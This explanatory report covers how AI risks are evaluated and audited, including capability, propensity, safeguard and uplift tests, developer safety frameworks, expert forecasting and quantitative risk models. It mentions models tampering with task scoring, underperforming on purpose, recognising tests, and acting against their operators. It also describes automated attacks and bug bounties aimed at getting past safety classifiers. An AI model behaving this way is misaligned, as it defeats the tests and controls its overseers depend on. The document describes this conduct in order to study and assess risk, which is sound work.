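# Which evaluations and audits are needed to assess likely and severe AI risks

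## Risk scenarios, evaluations and audits defined

AI developers, governments and independent organisations run tests, called evaluations, to judge whether AI models could contribute to severe harm, such as an epidemic, a crippling cyberattack, or AI systems that act against their operators and that nobody can readily stop. For the same purpose, they sometimes also carry out inspections, called audits, of the companies that build the models.

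Suppose a model scores above expert virologists on a written exam about laboratory work with viruses, and an official has to say whether a deliberate epidemic has become more likely. The official can't tell from the score alone, because it would be the same whether or not the model adds to the risk. Perhaps nobody who wants to start an epidemic can do the laboratory work, however good the advice. The public version of the model may refuse such questions, or a determined person may have been able to find the same advice in textbooks. But the model may also supply the one thing that people with bad intentions had lacked.

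### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as high voltage, a pathogen, or a model's ability to find flaws in software. *Harm* is the resulting damage, such as deaths, illness, or a lasting power outage. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period, and *severity* is how bad it would be. *Risk* combines likelihood with severity.

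*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this vocabulary from international standards and gives examples of how older industries use it. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A model's exam score is evidence about a hazard, but however carefully the exam is marked, the score does not give the probability of harm per hour or year of use.

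A *risk scenario* describes a path by which an AI system leads to harm, and names the actors, the steps and the size of the harm. Someone has to write one down to get from a hazard to a risk. For example, "A small group with undergraduate training in biology uses a public model to obtain and release a known pathogen, and at least ten thousand people die" is a risk scenario, whether or not it is probable, while "AI-enabled bioterrorism" is too vague to be one. The added detail lets people disagree with particular parts of the scenario.

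The official's question also contains the word "become", so answering it requires an earlier baseline. Developers often report *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes to risk relative to some comparison. Ziosi and colleagues find that these comparisons vary a good deal and may be with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If every company compares its new model with the previous generation of models, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising, and no single comparison will show the total increase.

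### Four kinds of evaluation

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do at its best. This requires *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out the model's full ability. The virology exam is a capability evaluation, provided the examiners did this. Without elicitation, a low score may only mean that the examiners didn't try hard enough.

*Propensity evaluations* measure what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. Evaluators might give a model a programming task that it can complete honestly or by tampering with the scoring, and count how often it tampers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI. He sees strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they aren't pursuing any long-term goal beyond it. Tests of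 what a model can do couldn't support this claim about what it tends to do. The claim also depends on models behaving the same way under test as elsewhere, which evaluators have begun to doubt.

A *safeguard evaluation* tests the barriers around a model rather than the model's abilities. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to screen for dangerous requests, including requests about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to attack those classifiers. It compared the system with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders for finding ways past the classifiers. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outsiders' combined efforts. Anthropic judged the result itself and says it met the goal.

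*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it, so an uplift evaluation has to test people. In the virology case, evaluators might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, set both the same harmless laboratory task, and compare how many in each group finish. This comes closer to answering the official's question than the exam does, because a model can know a great deal and still add little to what a person could have done with public sources.

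Which tests matter most depends on the scenario. When a human uses the model to do harm, tests of uplift and safeguards matter most, and the model's propensity, or inclination to act in certain ways, matters mostly through its willingness to refuse. If the AI system itself acts against its operators, there may be no malicious human to uplift, so propensity becomes the main thing to test.

### Evaluations and audits

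An evaluation produces a new measurement. In an *audit*, a party other than the team responsible checks claims about a model, a system or a company against evidence. An outside laboratory that gives a model the virology exam at a developer's request is running an evaluation. It is auditing if it checks whether the developer gave the exam to the same model that it later released, and whether the published score matches the logs. An audit may well include new evaluations, and it can range from a check of documents to months of access similar to an employee's.

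Sources use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. NPR counts checks of a company's safety protocols as a type of evaluation, and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 refers to an "independent external auditor or evaluator" as if either would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), puts testing and auditing under one principle for legislation and evaluators embedded in companies under a separate principle.

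Audits can find things that model evaluations cannot. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, to review internal data and interview staff about how fast its AI development was moving. METR also read the unredacted text of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR found that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's claim was therefore true by only 0.03, which no test of a Claude model could have shown.

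### The usual procedure in safety frameworks

Developers tie their tests to decisions through a *safety framework*, a published policy that links *capability thresholds* (levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop) to evaluations and precautions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, drew a common procedure out of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For models that don't exist yet it has five steps, and the virology case fits them easily enough:

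1. Name the threats, meaning the ways in which future systems could cause harm. Here, a novice gets a model's help in making a pathogen.
2. Find the precursor abilities that would appear before the dangerous one. Explaining why a routine virus culture failed might be such an ability.
3. Design proxy tasks, safe stand-ins that measure the precursor, such as exam questions about failed experiments.
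4. Try to get the current model to do the proxy tasks.
5. If it succeeds, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

For a model that already exists, evaluators skip the precursors and build proxies for the dangerous ability itself. If the model succeeds on these proxies, the developer withholds it or pauses further training until the risk is resolved.

This procedure relies mainly on what developers infer from failure. When a model can't do the proxy tasks, the developer infers that it can't do the dangerous task either and carries on. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, point out that this inference depends on several conditions. Success at the proxy tasks must be *necessary* for success at the real task. If there is a way to make a pathogen that doesn't require the tested skills, failing the test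 doesn't rule out the danger. The list of threats must be complete, and the evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as an attacker could. For future models, precursors of dangerous capabilities must also appear early enough for someone to act on them.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, given enough help from experts who understand the attackers. They are much more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find a route that no human evaluator had thought of, or underperform on purpose. They propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development would be halted where the justifications are inadequate.

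A pass is also ambiguous, because the tested ability is necessary for causing harm but may not be sufficient. A model that can explain why a culture failed may still be far from able to help anyone start an epidemic. The procedure therefore treats a pass as a reason for precaution, which is a sensible rule but doesn't give the official an estimate of risk.

### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic's framework is a good one to check this against because its first version, from 2023, is one of the three frameworks that Barnett and Thiergart read. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the opening step of the procedure. The company still names threats, sets thresholds and uses evaluations as evidence. The four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes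 settings, and AI that automates research and development.

Anthropic no longer sets fixed tests. It writes that it can't say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It began moving away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it replaced prespecified evaluations with a duty to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because preset tests might miss emerging risks or might be too cautious. Version 3.4 has no list of precursor abilities either. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must set out the threats, the evidence, the precautions and the risk that remains despite them.

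Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its argument about misaligned AI systems on eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to declare a similar assumption, and Anthropic now both declares it and argues for it. The report also lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This kind of argument is harder to check than a pass mark, because readers have to judge whether the eight claims together make a sound argument instead of looking up whether a model passed.

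The rule about stopping has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model past a threshold still needed the matching safeguards before deployment, with some room for interim measures. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if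 it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated officer weigh the Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other companies' models are.

A threshold can now also be met without any model passing a test. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as crossed if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress, can plausibly attribute the doubling largely to automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, that is a ninefold gain, and a doubled year would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold. On 10 November 2026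 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met this threshold. In the filing, as quoted by Zinner, it based this judgement on what it expects "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have crossed the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the finding came from a forecast rather than from a test result, which is what triggered action in the 2024 procedure.

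Precautions have also become less tied to tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that at the end of November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

This is only one company. Ziosi and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026 and found that developers still most often decide what risk to accept using capability thresholds, which are a proxy for risk and don't express how likely or severe any harm would be.

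### From forecast to decision

The five-step procedure leaves out two steps that the official with the exam score needs. It starts from a list of threats without estimating how likely or severe each one is, and it goes from the test to the action without assessing how the result affects the probability of harm.

The full chain runs from forecast to scenario, steps, tests, inference and decision. The *forecast* comes first because there are far more conceivable harms than anyone can test for, and someone has to judge which are probable and severe enough to test. A *scenario* then specifies who does what, with which system, and how many people suffer. It divides into *steps*, such as obtaining, growing and releasing a pathogen, and the attacker might fail at any of them. Each *test* provides evidence about a single step. The virology exam tests know-how, so if lack of know-how was never the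 obstacle, even a perfect score changes the risk estimate very little.

*Inference* means using a test result to draw conclusions about the corresponding step in real life, and then about the probability of the whole scenario. Ziosi and colleagues find limited guidance on how to incorporate evaluation results into a wider risk model, so this inference often depends on someone's judgement. The last part is the *decision* to release the model, restrict it, delay it, or spend the money on disease surveillance instead. Severity matters again here, because a small increase in the chance of a very large epidemic can justify a delay that a much bigger increase in the chance of a minor outbreak would not.

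## Judging which scenarios are likely and severe

Risk assessment begins with a list of scenarios, because nobody will forecast or test for a scenario they haven't thought of. Other industries have drawn up such lists for decades. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and suggested how AI developers could use them. They warned that these techniques won't be enough on their own.

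### Finding scenarios

In *scenario analysis*, a team imagines a future, such as one in which models can operate laboratory equipment, and asks what could go wrong. In the *fishbone method*, the team starts with a harm, such as a week without electricity, and works backwards until they reach causes that somebody could test for or prevent. The fishbone method works poorly for races between companies, where each firm's haste is both a cause and an effect of the others'.

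A *taxonomy*, or structured list of hazards, helps a team notice what it has missed. Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies more strongly than the other two techniques, though a long list can look complete when it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues find such a gap in developers' frameworks, which focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on where people deploy it. A model with access to a hospital's computers belongs in a different scenario from the same model in a chat window, even though the model's capabilities are the same in both.

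Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make the search more systematic in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to calculate the probability of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor core. An analyst assessing a power grid can list its generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates. But a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

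The adapted method therefore starts from aspects of the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its *affordances*, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do. Assessors check these aspects for hazards, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, working both forward from the hazard and backward from the harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they lack the data for precise figures, and they write down their assumptions. The method still depends on which hazards and pathways the assessors can think of.

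### Estimating likelihood and severity

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. AI has incident records too, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these collections rely on voluntary reports. The recorded incidents may therefore be the ones that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most probable or severe. The records can help estimate the risk of fraud, which is common, but they are little use for an event that has never happened.

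For such events, assessors ask people for forecasts. In the *Delphi technique*, experts give forecasts separately, often anonymously, and a coordinator collates them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more elaborate exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, and they tried to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

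The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even an official who knew which expert to trust would therefore still be quite uncertain.

The exact question a panel was asked also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed this wording after critics noticed that the experts had been asked a different question. The average expert had expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Using that figure in a risk model as the probability of the scenario would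 be a mistake.

Written scenarios are more useful as a source of steps to examine than as estimates of likelihood. *AI 2027*, a narrative that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. It gives a sequence of events with dates, which readers can later check. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even as it makes the story more convincing.

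### Three ways to rank the same scenarios

After a panel has made its estimates, it still has to decide which scenarios to prioritize. The following example uses made-up numbers and counts only harm over the next five years that wouldn't have happened without AI. Expected deaths are the chance of the event multiplied by the average number of deaths if it happens.

| Invented scenario | Chance | Average deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Deaths in the worst case |
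|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware shuts down hospitals | 50% | 20 | 10 | 500 |
| Attackers cut off a power grid in winter | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| A small group starts an epidemic | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 | 10 million |

Ransomware is the most likely scenario, followed by the grid scenario and then the epidemic. Evaluators who prioritize by likelihood would first test whether a model helps ordinary criminals write malicious software and convincing emails, and whether its safeguards stop them. The advantage of starting with ransomware is that evaluators will soon be able to check their tests against real incidents.

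Ranked by expected loss, the grid scenario comes first, followed by the epidemic and then ransomware. The first test would then be whether an AI agent can get from an office network into the controls of a simulated power station. Cost-benefit analysis would suggest this ranking, but Ziosi and colleagues consider such analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it does not handle hard-to-quantify harms well.

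Ranking the scenarios by their worst case puts the epidemic first, then the grid, then ransomware. The money would go first to an uplift trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work. This protects against the loss that a society would find hardest to recover from. But it ignores probability, so people could set the agenda by imagining scenarios with more deaths, however unlikely those scenarios are.

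The expected-loss ranking is sensitive to the probability estimates, although it looks like a sensible compromise. If the chance of an epidemic is 1% instead of 0.1%, expected deaths rise to 500 and the epidemic ranks first, but if the chance is 0.01%, they fall to 5 and it ranks last. The tournament's AI experts gave probabilities of extinction that differed by more than this.

### The risks that authorities single out

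The EU has dealt with this partly by making some categories compulsory. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary means for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the code, developers must always assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
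- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas to search: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk they identify, developers have to write scenarios of how it could come about.

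The code also calls for forecasts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers divide risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on aggregate forecasts, but developers have to justify it. Where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, the chapter invokes the precautionary principle, and developers are expected to consider current trends in research and adoption.

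The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, has no such legal role. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as an overview of the consensus on risks and safety practices. It covers more than the code's four compulsory categories and sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society.

A compulsory list stops a developer from leaving out an inconvenient category. Two of the four, cyber offence and manipulation, have no counterpart among the capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. But the list doesn't rank anything. "Loss of control" covers both an agent that deletes a customer's files and one that takes over a data centre, so the developer still has to choose between likely and severe scenarios within each category.

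### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Many risk scenarios depend on when models will acquire some ability, and forecasts of this can be checked. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Models did much better than most participants had expected on three standard tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading of long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four results, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

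Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat that rule.

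The newer panel has made the same kind of error about AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

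One result on one benchmark is weak evidence for this. As a reader pointed out beneath the article, the set contained just 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one. The jump from one to five is real, but two more correct answers would have raised the score from 33% to 47%.

A survey from April and May 2026 is harder to dismiss, because it used a different measure and the forecasts again looked low within weeks. The panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.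 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that panellists now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they did nine months earlier.

Evaluators should therefore prepare tests for abilities that the median forecast places several years away. Forecasts of *harm* aren't necessarily too low as well, because the ability that improves may not be the one that attackers lack. The 2022 tournament doesn't settle whether they are, since participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with how probable they thought long-term catastrophes were.

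### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote before most of these results were in, think that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI-caused extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a theory. AI-caused extinction has no similar past events, and there is no theory from which to derive its probability. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur, but nothing comparable exists for technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and when Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations, they found much the same speculation that other people engage in.

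A thought experiment suggests that a good track record cannot stand in for an explanation when the risks are very small. Forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. F is clearly better, but G's floor affects only about one event in a hundred. If ε is that floor, here 0.01, F's average lead is roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and roughly ε³ under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Leads that small are hard to distinguish from luck. The number of forecasts needed to detect them grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts here.

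These numbers are enormous because hardly any of the events in the set-up are rare. Testing G on rare events alone would reveal the fault much sooner. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. But nobody has 300 resolved questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so this test is more useful for checking forecasts of other rare events.

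Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety or take up forecasting, and the logarithmic scoring rule sets an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Officials may also not know how to interpret the estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

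Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful, including for policy. She discloses that she works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One of her arguments is that numerical forecasts create accountability, because others can track who has been right about AI progress, which they can't do with vague warnings. This works well for milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting, but it provides no way to score a forecast of extinction.

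Aryeh Englander posted another reply in the comments on the essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy should also help if the risk is high.

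Englander is right about the asymmetry, but it doesn't refute their main point that a government owes people a better reason than a guess when it stops them from doing something. A forecast can be much less reliable if it is only used to choose a test, because a laboratory trial takes away nobody's freedom. A 0.1% estimate that is far too uncertain to justify halting AI development may be enough to justify finding out more.

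### Choosing tests when forecasts differ a hundredfold

The gap between forecasters can be even wider than a hundredfold, as with the 20% and 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on which average is used. Suppose one forecaster in the invented example puts the epidemic at 1% and another at 0.01%. The simple mean is about 0.5%, which gives 250 expected deaths and ranks the epidemic first. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 0.1%, which ranks it second, behind the grid. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that simple means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, while a discussion of the essay concedes that there are reasonable arguments for either method. An official who accepts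 a pooled number also accepts the method behind it, perhaps without knowing it.

It's more useful to ask how high the probability must be to change the decision. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who works on models of AI risk makes this the first step of any assessment, since people care about the probability of doom mainly because it affects which trade-offs they would accept. In the example, the epidemic takes priority over the grid once its probability reaches 0.2%. Forecasters who estimate 1% and 5% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because either number puts the epidemic first, but those who estimate 0.01% and 1% need to find out why they disagree.

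If evaluators can't settle the disagreement in time, they can look for a choice that works reasonably well whoever is right. Planners in climate and disaster work do this with *robust decision making*, which tries out each option against many plausible futures. Ziosi and colleagues note that it remains largely untested for frontier AI. Suppose there is money for two of the three tests. The grid scenario ranks first or second at all three epidemic probabilities, so it gets one. Giving the other to the epidemic would be a mistake if the true chance of an epidemic is 0.01%, because the epidemic would then have 5 expected deaths and ransomware 10. Giving it to ransomware would be a much larger mistake if the true chance is 1%, because the epidemic would then have 500 expected deaths. The epidemic therefore gets the second test.

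The same reasoning would favour any scenario with a big enough death toll, however far-fetched. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. A high death toll alone shouldn't justify spending part of the test budget on a scenario. Its proponents should also have to say what an attacker or an AI system would do at each stage, and which result would persuade them that one of those stages is infeasible.

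## Breaking a scenario into steps that can be tested

A *risk model* breaks a scenario into causal steps and assigns each a probability or quantity. Once someone has described what an attacker would do at each step, analysts can estimate the steps separately and combine the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

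Engineers can lay out the steps in several ways. A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards, marking where several events must all happen and where any one is enough. An *event tree* starts from a first event, such as an employee opening a malicious email, and branches forwards depending on what succeeds or fails next. In a *Bayesian network*, the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it, so new evidence about one event changes the estimates for others. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), fault trees and event trees were first used on a large scale in a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

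### The six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted these tools to AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts list types of attacker, target and attack, and pick a few representative combinations.
2. Divide each scenario into things an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
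3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each of these factors when attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose *indicators*, measurable quantities such as benchmark scores that bear on particular factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

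The formula behind the method is short:

Risk = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For attacks by people, the frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected loss rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

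If an attacker must complete every stage, analysts calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the stages, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. If two independent routes lead to the same harm, with success probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). For example, two routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of 9.75%.

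### Finding the bottleneck

For example, a attacker may have to get into a company's network, move through it unnoticed, and lock the files that matter. If the probabilities of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. An AI model that raises the last probability to 0.4 doubles the risk to 10%. Raising the first probability to 0.6 instead increases the risk by only a fifth, to 6%.

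Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, an AI model's effect on the overall risk depends on the proportion by which it changes each one. A model that made the first stage certain would only double the risk, while one that made the last stage certain would multiply it by five. Evaluators who can fund only one test should therefore test the last stage, the *bottleneck*, since they could learn little about the risk from even a very high score on the first.

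A stage's low probability of success is a reason to test it only if AI could raise that probability. If most attacks failed because victims refused to pay, better hacking skills wouldn't change that. Bottlenecks also change as AI improves. Once AI has made the last stage certain to succeed, the attack's overall probability of success is 25%, and only the other two stages can stop the attacker. A test suite that targeted the right stage last year may now be measuring one that every model passes.

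Murray and colleagues use the same reasoning to save their experts time. In their cyber work, they don't ask experts how AI would change a stage that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because even making that stage certain to succeed would raise the overall estimate by less than a fifth.

### The ransomware model

The method's first full trial was on cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, and asked human experts about one of them. In that scenario, about ten criminals with around $1 million in funding attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They lock the companies' data and also steal it so they can threaten to publish it, hoping for a ransom of about $100,000.

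The team described the stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving between machines. They left out any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. For the baseline, they used case studies, government and police data, and figures from security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These sources are incomplete because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, and figures for the same quantity can differ widely.

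An outside expert reviewed each baseline, but a busy reviewer might approve the estimates without checking them. The modellers tested this on one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he read the estimates carefully, though it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

The indicators came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each with a rough difficulty rating based on how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for marking.

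The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to imagine that a certain benchmark task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and then estimate factors such as how many groups would attempt this kind of attack if they had full access to that model. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters and then estimated again.

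They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't go above 1. The spread in the quantities also widened as the imagined AI became more capable.

The quantities strongly affect the total because their ranges are lopsided. The modellers use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely number of attempts is 10 but the range runs from 5 to 100, the mean is about 24, more than twice the most likely value. In the ransomware results, the experts' mean estimate of total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution, which means that a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected loss.

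### Letting an AI model play the experts

Getting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security professionals. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that were each 70% too low would give less than 3% of the correct total. The humans' estimate of how much AI increases the risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

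The other eight risk models rely entirely on the simulated experts. The best AI available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But they had also given narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and so lowered the mean. A fall in risk that comes from a narrower range is not evidence about how AI affects attackers. This result illustrates why Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

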